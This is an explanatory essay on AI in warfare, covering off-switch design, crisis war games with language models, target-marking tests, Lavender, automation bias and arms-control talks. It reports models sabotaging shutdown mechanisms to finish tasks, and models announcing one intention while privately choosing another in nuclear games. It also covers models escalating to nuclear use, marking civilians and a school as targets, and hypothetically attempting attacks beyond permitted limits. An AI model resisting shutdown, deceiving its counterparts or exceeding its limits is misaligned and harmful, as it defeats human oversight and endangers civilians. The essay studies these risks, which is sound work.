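In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) identify another way a machine's incentive to ask a human can fail. Developers often train systems by making people choose between two options, even when the people think the two can't be compared. An officer forced to choose between two terrible strikes may pick one on Monday and the other on Tuesday. The machine would treat her as unreliable and have less reason to ask her, although her answers changed only because she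 couldn't compare the strikes.

They propose ranking an order to stop above every other goal, so that no military gain could outweigh it. This would keep the off switch working even when the machine is sure of itself, though it would not make the machine ask before it acts. The ranking would also have to hold in practice, and they cite tests in which language models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

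### Limiting how hard a machine optimises

In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed another safeguard, the quantilizer, which does not require the machine to be uncertain. It starts from a set of ordinary actions, such as the plans trained officers would produce, and ranks them by its objective. It then chooses at random from the top fraction *q* instead of searching for the single highest score.

A quantilizer that chooses from the top 1% is at most 100 times as likely to pick any given plan as the officers were. If one in 10,000 of the officers' plans would cause a disaster that the objective doesn't count, the quantilizer will pick a disastrous plan at most one time in 100. Choosing from the top 10% reduces that limit to one in 1,000, but the chosen plans score lower on average. An ordinary optimiser has no such limit and will choose a disastrous plan every time if that plan scores highest.

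The guarantee depends on how safe the starting plans are. If officers often propose striking rooftops with families below, the quantilizer may do so even more often. The risk also adds up with use, so at one in 100 per choice, an army that makes 100 such choices could expect up to one disaster.

### Asking for help in a war

A machine needs a working link to ask a person what to do, and enemies jam links. If the drone over the rooftop holds back whenever it loses contact, a cheap jammer can protect a rocket crew. If it strikes instead, the jamming removes the human judgement that was supposed to protect the family. In its 2012 policy, the Pentagon required semi-autonomous drones to hold back. An army losing a battle would be under great pressure to let them strike.

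Waiting is also risky, because the man may fire before anyone answers. In the off-switch example, with 90% confidence and a person who is always right, asking is still worthwhile unless the delay destroys more than about 44% of the benefit of a correct strike. At 99% confidence, the limit is only 4%. A very confident machine will therefore strike without asking if the delay would destroy even a small part of the benefit, which is another reason false confidence is dangerous.

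The person who answers may also know less than the machine. She may see only one compressed picture and the machine's summary while handling dozens of other requests. If she approves 95% of requests whether they are right or wrong, asking her is worth 0.95 when the machine is 90% confident, which is less than striking at once. A machine that calculated this would have a reason to stop asking, but it would be better to give her more time and show her the evidence against the strike.

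But she may know things the drone cannot see, such as that an aid worker has just phoned to report people sheltering in the building. She may also have the authority to decide how much risk to the family is acceptable, and better cameras don't help the drone decide that. A commander can settle part of that question before launch, when he has hours to think and there is no jamming. He might rule that the drone may not strike a roof if the chance of a family below is above 10%, in which case it would warn the bus. His rule covers only the situations he thought of, so the drone still needs a safe way to handle the rest.

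## Do more capable AI models make better military judgements in tests?

An army cannot foresee every situation, so it might hope that a more intelligent machine will judge the unforeseen ones well. Researchers can test this by giving weaker and stronger AI models the same military problem and comparing their choices. Anthropic's drone tests compared models' technical skill in this way, and the stronger models wrote better flight software. Judgement is harder to test because people often disagree about the right answer. Most researchers have also compared models from different companies, which differ in training as well as ability.

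### The first crisis games

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and co-authors put five language models in charge of fictional countries. Salon's *Does AI want to nuke us?* (2024) quotes their finding that most of the models escalated, even in scenarios that began without a conflict. None of the five showed statistically significant de-escalation in any of the three scenarios.

GPT-3.5 was the most aggressive model, and its more capable successor, GPT-4, did better. But the researchers also tested GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that makes a model helpful and cautious. Its explanation for a nuclear attack was "We have it! Let's use it." Since the two versions of GPT-4 have much the same knowledge, any difference in their behaviour would probably come from that later training.

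Salon wrote that most of the models would choose to launch a nuclear strike. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) describes the same results more cautiously, saying that some models entered arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use.

Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and co-authors compared language models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, reacted strongly to how the scenario was framed, and could not represent meaningful differences between opponents. All these models are now several generations old.

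### Nuclear crises between newer models

Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played once against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

On every turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its rival's next move. It then publicly announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 options, described only in words, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a harsher one to represent an accident, and told only the side whose action it had replaced.

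The table shows how often each model reached each of four levels of escalation. Signalling means alerts and demonstrations, tactical weapons are for use on the battlefield, and strategic strikes are much larger attacks on the rival country.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
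| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played only 14 sides, counting both sides of the game against itself, so a single result changes these figures by 7 percentage points. Gemini reached all-out war once, by deliberate choice. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times by accident, when the simulation escalated a choice that was already extreme. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up about 7% of choices.

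The models also behaved differently under deadlines. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. Still, testing GPT-5.2 only without a deadline would have made it seem unusually restrained.

GPT-5.2's opponents misjudged it after it failed to carry out threats. In one game, Claude was close to victory one turn before the end and thought GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening because it had not carried out a threat. GPT-5.2 then threatened strategic strikes and won. In another game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding a real attack, but still predicted that it would hold back. Payne concludes that identifying a risk does not guarantee acting on it.

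Better prediction did not lead to restraint either. In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts were the most accurate, missing by an average of 85 points on a scale that reached 1,000, compared with 97 for GPT-5.2 and 149 for Gemini. Claude also used tactical nuclear weapons most often over the whole tournament. In one game it threatened strategic strikes on the same turn that it wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks" of further escalation.

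Some of this escalation may have been competent play. Every game had a winner, and in two games a model won outright with a nuclear strike on the last turn. A model that treated winning as its goal had a reason to strike, just as the planner in the earlier example had a reason to break the water main. The results therefore show what the models did in a contest they could win with nuclear weapons, which may differ from what they would advise a government that had to live with the consequences.

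Payne's newer models used nuclear weapons in most games, while Rivera's older models rarely did. This does not show that newer models are more aggressive, because Payne began with nuclear superpowers already in a crisis and some of Rivera's scenarios began without a conflict. The newer models' reasoning was clearly more elaborate. One of Rivera's models justified peace talks by reciting the opening of *Star Wars*, while Payne's models tracked their rivals' reputations and planned deceptions. Neither study gives any reason to think that better reasoning made the newer models more peaceful.

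### Asking the same question five times

Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, tested many more separate decisions. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about how far to escalate in a crisis. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country and adding sentences that raised the pressure. They gave each of eight models every prompt five times, shuffling the order of the options, and collected about 380,000 answers.

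In the escalation scenarios, each model could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear force ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of these answers recommended a threat.

An average can hide rare but extreme recommendations. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview recommended no escalation more often than any other model, in 58% of answers, but it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9%. A government might reasonably prefer a model that recommends many more conventional threats but never a nuclear strike.

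The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on about a third of those prompts no answer appeared more than three times. An officer who asked once would see one confident recommendation and no sign that another run might give a different one. Asking several times would reveal the disagreement, though five matching answers could still be wrong.

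Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues point out that varying advice by country may be strategically appropriate, but they could not test this because their scenarios had no correct answers. They also tested only one version from each family of models, so their results show that the choice of model matters, but not whether a more capable version would choose better.

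### Knowing the law and following it

A model can explain a legal rule correctly and then break it. Futurism's *Hegseth's New Pentagon AI Is Telling Military Personnel His Boat Strike Was Completely Illegal* describes a Reddit post in which someone asked the Pentagon's chatbot about an order to fire a second missile at two survivors clinging to a wrecked boat. The chatbot reportedly replied that the order was clearly illegal and that a service member would have to disobey it. An unnamed military source told another news outlet that the chatbot had given a similar answer. This evidence is weak, but the reported answer states the law correctly, and a language model could plausibly learn it from published manuals.

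That exchange doesn't show what the model would do if it were planning the attack, but Payne's games give a hint. When GPT-5.2 chose to expand a nuclear campaign, one of the most destructive options available, it used the language of distinction, describing the strikes as "strictly limited to military targets".

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested conduct more directly by running 90 simulated crises in three regions of the world, with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 or Llama 3.1 making the decisions over many turns. He counted how often the models chose civilian targets, or targets with both civilian and military uses, and gave each strike a value for its expected civilian casualties.

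All three models chose to attack civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. Gemini's average casualty value was also lower, at 17.6 compared with 28.4. Gemini was the newest of the three, which gives some support to the idea that more capable models behave better. But Google and Meta trained their models differently, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of training from the effect of ability.

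The models also became more tolerant of civilian harm as a crisis went on. The average casualty value rose by about two-thirds, from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. A legal exam, or any test limited to a single decision at the start, would not have shown this change.

Drinkall doesn't claim to predict how military versions of these models would behave. The difference between Llama and Gemini still matters in practice, because armies are already building on such models. His list of American projects includes Defense Llama, a version of Llama 3 that Scale AI adapted for planning and analysing adversaries. That adaptation could have made the model more or less careful about civilians, and testing the public version can't show which.

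### Marking targets in pictures

In November 2026, Vals AI, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI models, published a study of how such models respond when asked to find military targets. CNews' *ИИ-модели OpenAI, Anthropic и Google при тестировании наводили дроны на скорую* (2026) describes three tests of 14 models. In one, the models marked targets in artificial pictures made to look like drone footage. In another, they reported whether people were visible, and those that answered yes then received a picture of the same place after an air strike. The third used real satellite pictures of Minab, where the school destroyed in February stood beside a military compound.

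NDTV reports that, when asked plainly, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 marked at least one target in 73% of its responses to the drone pictures, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 71%. Three smaller models from other companies did so in 78% or 79%. The scenes included soldiers and military vehicles, so these are not error rates. But Opus 5.5 also marked ambulances, medical staff and, in one scene, 14 civilians. Several models marked soldiers who were surrendering.

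In the test with questions about people, even correct answers could contribute to harm. Opus 5.5 correctly reported two small children and four adults who were civilians or surrendering soldiers, and the next picture showed that explosives had hit them. The model then refused to continue, writing that its answers seemed to be "the confirmation step before strikes on people", according to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*. CNews says GPT-6 Astra also stopped after a few steps, while most models carried on after seeing the dead. Working out the purpose of the questions takes intelligence, and it led two strong models to stop, but only after the simulated attacks had begun.

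According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*, the Minab test used pictures from 2024 and 2025, years after a wall separated the school from the compound. The researchers asked each model for coordinates or a box around each target, and counted the school as marked if a box covered it or a point fell inside its outline. A carelessly drawn box around the compound might therefore have counted, even if the model had not mistaken the school for a military building.

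Opus 5.5 marked the school in 22 of 32 plain trials (69%), according to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială ar putea încurca civilii cu țintele militare*. OpenAI's three models never did, though zero in 32 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 9%. All the trials concerned one school, so they are much stronger evidence about this site than about schools in general. The American planners had worked from outdated records, but Opus 5.5 made the same mistake even with recent pictures.

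### Willingness and accuracy

CNews reports that in plain trials OpenAI's models usually returned an empty list or refused. Either response would also have left a tank unmarked, so it does not show that the models recognised the school. Refusals depended heavily on how the researchers framed the request, and under another framing the models marked the school in 28% to 41% of trials.

How often a model marks the school depends on both its willingness to mark anything and its accuracy when it does. NDTV reports that Opus 5.5 marked something in 92% of its responses to satellite pictures. If that figure applies to the same trials in which it marked the school in 69% of all responses, then about 75% of the responses with any marks included the school (0.69 ÷ 0.92).

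Opus 5.5 was far more willing to mark a target than Opus 4.5, released a year earlier, which did so in only 6% of its satellite responses and so could have marked the school in at most 6%. If all of those Opus 4.5 responses had included the school, Opus 5.5 would have been more accurate when it answered, with *e* falling from 100% to 75%, but would still have marked the school more than eleven times as often.

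xAI's Grok moved in the opposite direction over the same period, from marking a target in 44% of satellite responses to 13%. These two trends are the nearest thing in the study to a direct test of capability, because they compare successive versions from the same developers. If greater capability by itself made models more willing to pick targets, or less, the two families should have moved the same way.

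The Vals researchers suggest that Anthropic's trend may be due to a change in the document that sets out how Claude should behave. They say the version the company published in January 2026 lacks the old version's emphasis on peacefulness. That explanation is possible, but the models also changed in many other ways between the two versions, and Vals could not test the effect of the document alone.

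Vals told the companies about its results on 1 November and waited two weeks before publishing, according to CNews. Anthropic said the examples were very clearly against its rules, that it bans users who do this, and that it had begun developing new safeguards before the report appeared. It also said today's most advanced systems are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI said it prohibits using its public models to facilitate violence and is developing further safeguards against misuse involving drones.

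Anthropic described the study as an assessment of Claude's image recognition, while NDTV says the researchers measured whether the models agreed to pick targets, not whether the targets were correct. Both descriptions are incomplete, because the 92% figure mostly measures willingness to pick targets, but whether a model marks a school also depends on what it recognises in the picture.

### Attacks outside the permitted targets

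Testers can also confuse a model's willingness to exceed its limits with its ability to do so. Suppose a simulation allows an older and a newer model to attack only certain targets. Both try to attack something else in 20% of runs, but the older model succeeds in one attempt in ten and the newer one in nine in ten. The older model then completes a forbidden attack in 2% of runs and the newer one in 18%.

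In this example, the newer model is no more likely than the older one to try to exceed its limits, but it would do nine times as much harm outside them. Testers who counted only completed attacks would mistake the older model's failed attempts for compliance, and might rely on the same limits for the newer model.

This matters for autonomous weapons because the draft from the Geneva talks relies on such limits to protect civilians. Testers should therefore count attempts as well as completed attacks. An army would also be safer if it enforced the limits with separate equipment or software that the model cannot change.

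### From test models to fielded systems

None of these experiments tested a weapon or targeting system that an army uses. UA.News' *Vals finds AI can label civilians as targets* says the models usually refused when asked to decide on strikes, so the researchers asked them to mark targets or look for people instead. *نقش هوش مصنوعی در هدف قرار دادن مدرسه میناب*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting by the Iranian agency Mehr News, adds that the tests left out military doctrine, legal review and human oversight. The Pentagon also uses government versions of some models, which Vals could not test.

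Those versions could be better or worse. Training on military pictures might help a model tell an ambulance from an armoured vehicle. But a military customer wants a system that marks targets when asked, so its version may refuse less often, and any remaining errors would reach the human reviewers. Legal officers and image analysts might catch them, but at Minab, several groups of reviewers who were approving targets very quickly missed an error in a human-made database.

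A large general-purpose model also suits a small drone poorly, because the model takes time to answer and the drone has little computing power. The Vals researchers see a more immediate risk in people using such models to label combat footage for training smaller targeting systems. A small system trained on pictures of ambulances labelled "target" could repeat the mistake, and it would have no general understanding of the situation that might lead it to stop.

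Decision-support systems match the tests more closely than armed drones do. In *Testing the Limits* (2026), Dorsey and a former OpenAI team leader argue that AI companies' advertised limits focus on extreme cases such as fully autonomous weapons, which draws attention away from the tools they are already helping to build to select, prioritise and validate targets. A company could keep its promise not to power an autonomous weapon while its model put a school on a target list for a tired officer to approve.

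The failures in these tests show what can go wrong, and an army that plans to use a related model should have to show that its own version does not fail in the same way. But the failure rates do not carry over to other conditions. A model that marked one school in 69% of trials might do so far more or less often with a different camera, a good map and a reviewer who had time to look.

To find out whether capability improves judgement, testers would need several versions of one model and many military and civilian sites that neither the models nor their developers had seen. Trained analysts would judge the same pictures for comparison. Suppose an older version marked 45% of the military sites and 5% of the civilian ones. If a newer version marked 90% and 2%, it would have become better at telling them apart. If it marked 90% and 10%, it would only be marking both kinds of site twice as often.

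## Do better single decisions mean less harm across a campaign?

If an army attacks 50 targets a year and 10% of them are the wrong target, it makes five wrong attacks a year. If new software cuts the error rate to 2% but lets the army attack 100 targets a day, the army makes two wrong attacks a day, or 730 a year. That is 146 times as many wrong attacks, even though each attack is one-fifth as likely to be wrong.

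The error rates are invented, but the target numbers come from Israel. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, told the news site Ynet in 2023 that the military used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a new system produced 100 a day during the war of May 2021. He said the military attacked about half of them. At a 2% error rate, that would mean one wrong attack a day, or 11 during the 11-day war, still more than double the old total of wrong attacks for a whole year.

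The expected number of wrong attacks is *N* × *e*, where *N* is the number of attacks and *e* is the share that are wrong. In the example, *N* rises 730-fold, so keeping the total at five would require an error rate of one in 7,300. Testers would need about 22,000 independent trials without an error to show that a system's error rate was that low.

### When more attacks could mean fewer deaths

More attacks can do less harm overall if they replace much heavier ones. Suppose an army makes 50 heavy attacks that each kill 20 civilians, for a total of 1,000 deaths. If it could achieve the same result with 500 precise attacks that each kill one civilian, the total would fall to 500. If it made 36,500 precise attacks, they would have to kill fewer than about 0.027 civilians each, on average, to keep the total below 1,000.

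Faster targeting might also shorten a war. Suppose shelling, hunger and disease kill 20 civilians a day during the war, and each wrong attack kills another ten. A slow, year-long campaign with five wrong attacks kills 7,350 civilians. A fast campaign with two wrong attacks a day kills 40 civilians a day, so it does less harm if it ends the war within about six months. If the war lasts a year, the fast campaign kills 14,600.

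The argument therefore depends on what an army does with its extra capacity. Once it has attacked the most important targets, it may stop or move on to targets that offer less military gain but put just as many bystanders at risk. American plans favour speed and quantity. NDTV reports that the targeting doctrine of April 2026 predicts AI will "increase the tempo of operations". *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a new headquarters, due to start operating by October 2027, whose mission is to build cheap uncrewed systems at scale. Neither plan shows whether the additional attacks would replace heavier ones.

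### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

The Israeli military has used at least two automated targeting tools in Gaza. The Gospel suggests buildings and other structures to attack, and Lavender suggests people. Most public information about Lavender comes from an April 2024 article by the journalist Yuval Abraham in *+972 Magazine* and the Hebrew site *Local Call*. He interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war.

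According to the officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and at one point it marked as many as 37,000 people. Staff checked several hundred of its results by hand and found that about 90% of those people had ties to Hamas. The army then approved it for wide use, about two weeks into the war. The people it wrongly marked included police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name, and people using a phone that a militant had once owned.

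A 10% error rate among 37,000 people would mean 3,700 wrongly marked. But the number marked depended on the cut-off score commanders chose, and a lower cut-off would probably have raised the error rate. Ties to Hamas also do not always make someone a lawful target, since Hamas ran Gaza's civil administration as well as an armed wing.

The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to check that it was a man. At that rate, one officer can approve 180 people an hour. If each of the 37,000 people instead got an hour of one officer's time, 100 officers working eight hours a day would need about 46 days.

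Two of the officers said the army accepted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians in an attack on a junior militant, and sometimes more than 100 for a senior commander. In December 2024, *The New York Times* reported that an order issued on the first day of the war let officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. In earlier wars, the *Times* said, officers had sometimes risked killing up to five, and only rarely ten or more.

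A limit on how many bystanders each attack may kill can matter much more than accuracy in identifying targets. Suppose an army makes 1,000 attacks that each kill 15 bystanders, and 100 of them are aimed at the wrong man. Perfect identification would spare those 100 men and, if the army attacked no one else instead, the 1,500 bystanders killed with them. The other 13,500 would still die. Fifteen was reportedly a limit and not an average, so this example shows how the policy works but does not estimate the actual toll.

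The Israeli military disputes the account, saying it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack. It also said that analysts must independently check each target and that commanders assess the expected civilian harm of each strike. Part of the disagreement is about practice, because officers can spend only 20 seconds on a check even when the rules require a proper one. Records of how long the checks took and how many targets officers rejected would help settle it.

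### Two American campaigns in Yemen

The United States bombed the Houthis, who control much of northern Yemen, in two campaigns. Operation Poseidon Archer ran from January 2024 to January 2025, and Operation Rough Rider ran from 15 March to 6 May 2025. Airwars estimated that Rough Rider killed at least 224 civilians in 52 days, and that all earlier American action in Yemen since 2002, including Poseidon Archer, killed 258.

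The US military was already using AI during the first campaign, so its use does not by itself explain the increase. In February 2024, an official at Central Command told Bloomberg that image-recognition software had helped find rocket launchers in Yemen.

The choice of targets also changed. Strikes in Poseidon Archer mostly hit launchers, radars and weapons stores, while those in Rough Rider also targeted Houthi leaders and economic sites. Airwars attributed 84 civilian deaths to a single attack on the Ras Isa fuel port, more than a third of the campaign's total. A fuel port is easy to recognise, so better recognition would not have saved the people working there.

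According to news reports, in early 2025 the Trump administration also loosened the rules on who could authorise strikes and moved to close Pentagon offices that worked on reducing civilian harm. Because the targets, rules and pace all changed together, researchers cannot tell from the totals what the software contributed. They would need to know which targets it proposed and compare them with similar targets that people had chosen under the same rules.

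### Will a reviewer catch the mistakes?

Automation bias weakens human approval of each target, the safeguard armies usually cite in response to worries about volume. This bias may have contributed to the reliance on Maven before the Minab strike.

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that usually pointed out important events, and all had gauges that were always correct. When the aid missed an event, students using it noticed the event 59% of the time, while students without an aid noticed 97% of the time. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, about 65% of its users followed the recommendation.

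Knowing a little about AI may make the problem worse. In an experiment published by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn in 2024, 9,000 adults from nine countries judged whether aircraft were friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after seeing advice from an AI or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it, while those who knew slightly more were prone to rely on it too much. This over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short training course could therefore give officers confidence in a system without teaching them when to doubt it. However, the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so officers might behave differently.

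During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the batteries operated largely automatically and that the army had trained their crews to trust the software.

Making a machine more reliable can make its remaining errors harder to catch. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and two co-authors had people search images of objects for tools. When half the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools, but when only 1% did, they missed 30%. In 2007, Nathan Bailey and Mark Scerbo found that people monitoring automated systems trusted them more when they were more reliable, and that the more people trusted a system, the worse they were at noticing its failures.

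The share of decisions that are still wrong after human review is *e*(1 − *c*), where *e* is the machine's error rate and *c* is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches. If a machine is wrong half the time and reviewers miss 7% of its errors, 3.5% of its decisions are uncorrected errors. If it is wrong 1% of the time and reviewers miss 30% of its errors, the figure is 0.3%, so the more accurate machine still does much less harm per decision.

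But reviewers under pressure can reverse this. Suppose a machine is wrong 10% of the time and careful reviewers catch 90% of its errors, so 1% of its decisions are wrong after review. An improved machine is wrong 2% of the time, but hurried reviewers catch 10% of its errors, so 1.8% of its decisions are wrong after review. At the volumes in the opening example, wrong attacks rise from one every two years to 657 a year.

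A method from airport security could partly solve this problem. Screening software sometimes inserts a false image of a weapon into an X-ray of a bag, which keeps staff alert and shows how many threats they miss. An army could similarly add known civilian sites to its reviewers' lists, provided those sites could never be sent to a weapon. If reviewers approved half of them, the army would know that human review was failing.

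### When automated systems meet

Two systems can each behave sensibly and still produce a bad result together. In 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two online booksellers were asking millions of dollars for a textbook about flies. One seller set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, probably to undercut it slightly. The other set its price at about 1.27 times the first one's, perhaps because it did not own the book and planned to buy a copy if someone ordered one. Each round raised both prices by about 27%, and one eventually passed $23 million.

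The same could happen between armed systems. Suppose one army's drones answer every attack with slightly less force than they received, while the enemy's answer with 27% more. After ten rounds, the force is nearly 11 times what it was at the start, and after 20 it is about 116 times. The force grows whenever the product of the two multipliers is above 1. Officers have time to notice and stop the escalation if each round takes a day, but they have less than half an hour to do so if each round takes a minute.

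Testing one army's system against fixed targets would not reveal the risk of escalation, because escalation depends on the enemy's rule for retaliation, which is secret. In a war game that RAND Corporation researchers reported in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation, though one game cannot show how likely this is. A more intelligent system might detect the pattern and hold back, but Payne's models sometimes identified the danger of escalation and escalated anyway. A fixed limit on automatic retaliation would be more dependable, if the army were willing to keep it when the enemy had no such limit.

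### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, a contract dispute made the reliability of AI weapons a public issue in the United States. Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted AI companies to accept "all lawful uses", according to PJ Media's opinion piece *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026). After Anthropic refused, he designated it a supply-chain risk, which blocked it from certain military contracts.

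Anthropic argues that today's most advanced models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person. Opus 5.5 marked ambulances and a school in the tests, which supports this. But the argument is about general-purpose models, and a narrow system such as a ship's automatic gun may be reliable enough for its task.

The Pentagon's reply is mostly about who should decide. It says private companies should not be able to constrain military action, according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026). The government also told the court that Anthropic's restrictions could disable military systems during operations. According to PJ Media, the court record describes Claude refusing some government requests, including requests about threat assessments and intercepted messages.

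Both sides are therefore worried about reliability, but about different failures. A commander cannot depend on a model that may refuse a lawful order halfway through an operation. A model that follows every order and mistakes an ambulance for a military vehicle puts civilians at risk. Removing the refusals would solve the commander's problem without making the model any better at recognising ambulances.

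On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin blocked the designation, calling it "illegal and baseless". On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld a separate one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The courts have not decided whether the models are good enough. The law in Lin's case focuses on hostile or malicious conduct, while the law in the appeals case covers anyone able to disrupt a system the government relies on. A presidential memorandum in June had already required agencies to write contracts that stop suppliers from disabling critical systems without federal approval, according to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026).

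Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons would not cover a decision-support system such as Lavender, because people approved the attacks.

### What American policy requires

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It does not ban them, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this does not mean a person must control each attack. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes the Pentagon as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That may describe the Pentagon's practice, but the directive defines autonomous weapons as ones that need no further human action.

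Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before troops receive them. The deputy defense secretary can waive these reviews if the military need is urgent. Some defensive systems are exempt, including supervised ones that protect bases and crewed ships from sudden attacks by missiles or other objects. An approved weapon needs a new review if its software, targets or surroundings change substantially. If a weapon cannot finish an attack within the intended time and area, it must stop or ask an operator for input.

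These rules mostly apply to one weapon at a time. The directive tells officials to work on minimum standards of reliability but does not set an error rate or limit the total mistakes in a campaign. It also excludes systems that are not weapons, which probably leaves out much targeting software. CSIS argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system. That would subject it to closer review, but reviewers would still need to consider how many targets it would produce.

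The Pentagon's 90-day deadline for updating the directive passed in early September, so a newer text may have replaced the 2023 version. The June memorandum also requires an annual review.

### The Red Cross proposal and the Geneva talks

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Its reason is that attackers must be able to foresee and limit the effects of their weapons. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that AI can make a weapon's behaviour harder to predict or explain.

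A weapon can have a low error rate and still be unpredictable. Suppose two weapons each choose the wrong target in 2% of attacks. One makes all its mistakes in fog, so a commander can avoid them by grounding it in fog. The other's mistakes follow no known pattern, so he can avoid them only by not using it. The second weapon's mistakes may also come in clusters, if every copy misidentifies the same unfamiliar building on the same morning.

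Soldiers are unpredictable too, so a ban could still lead to more deaths if Arkin is right that machines can do less harm than soldiers. The ICRC's proposal is more persuasive if nobody can determine a machine's error rate in real conditions, because an army would then be guessing about both the benefit and the harm.

In November 2026, states met in Geneva to decide what to do next. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Stop Killer Robots campaign had called for one year of negotiations on a binding agreement, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots'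 pact* reports that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the states agreed to "develop" an instrument.

Government experts now have two years to write it and recommend whether it should be binding. The ICRC called the decision a missed opportunity, while the UN's disarmament chief said a binding agreement was still possible. The experts' earlier draft would limit the number of attacks each weapon can make, but an army could get around this by launching more weapons. The talks work by consensus, so any of the convention's 128 parties can block what the experts propose.
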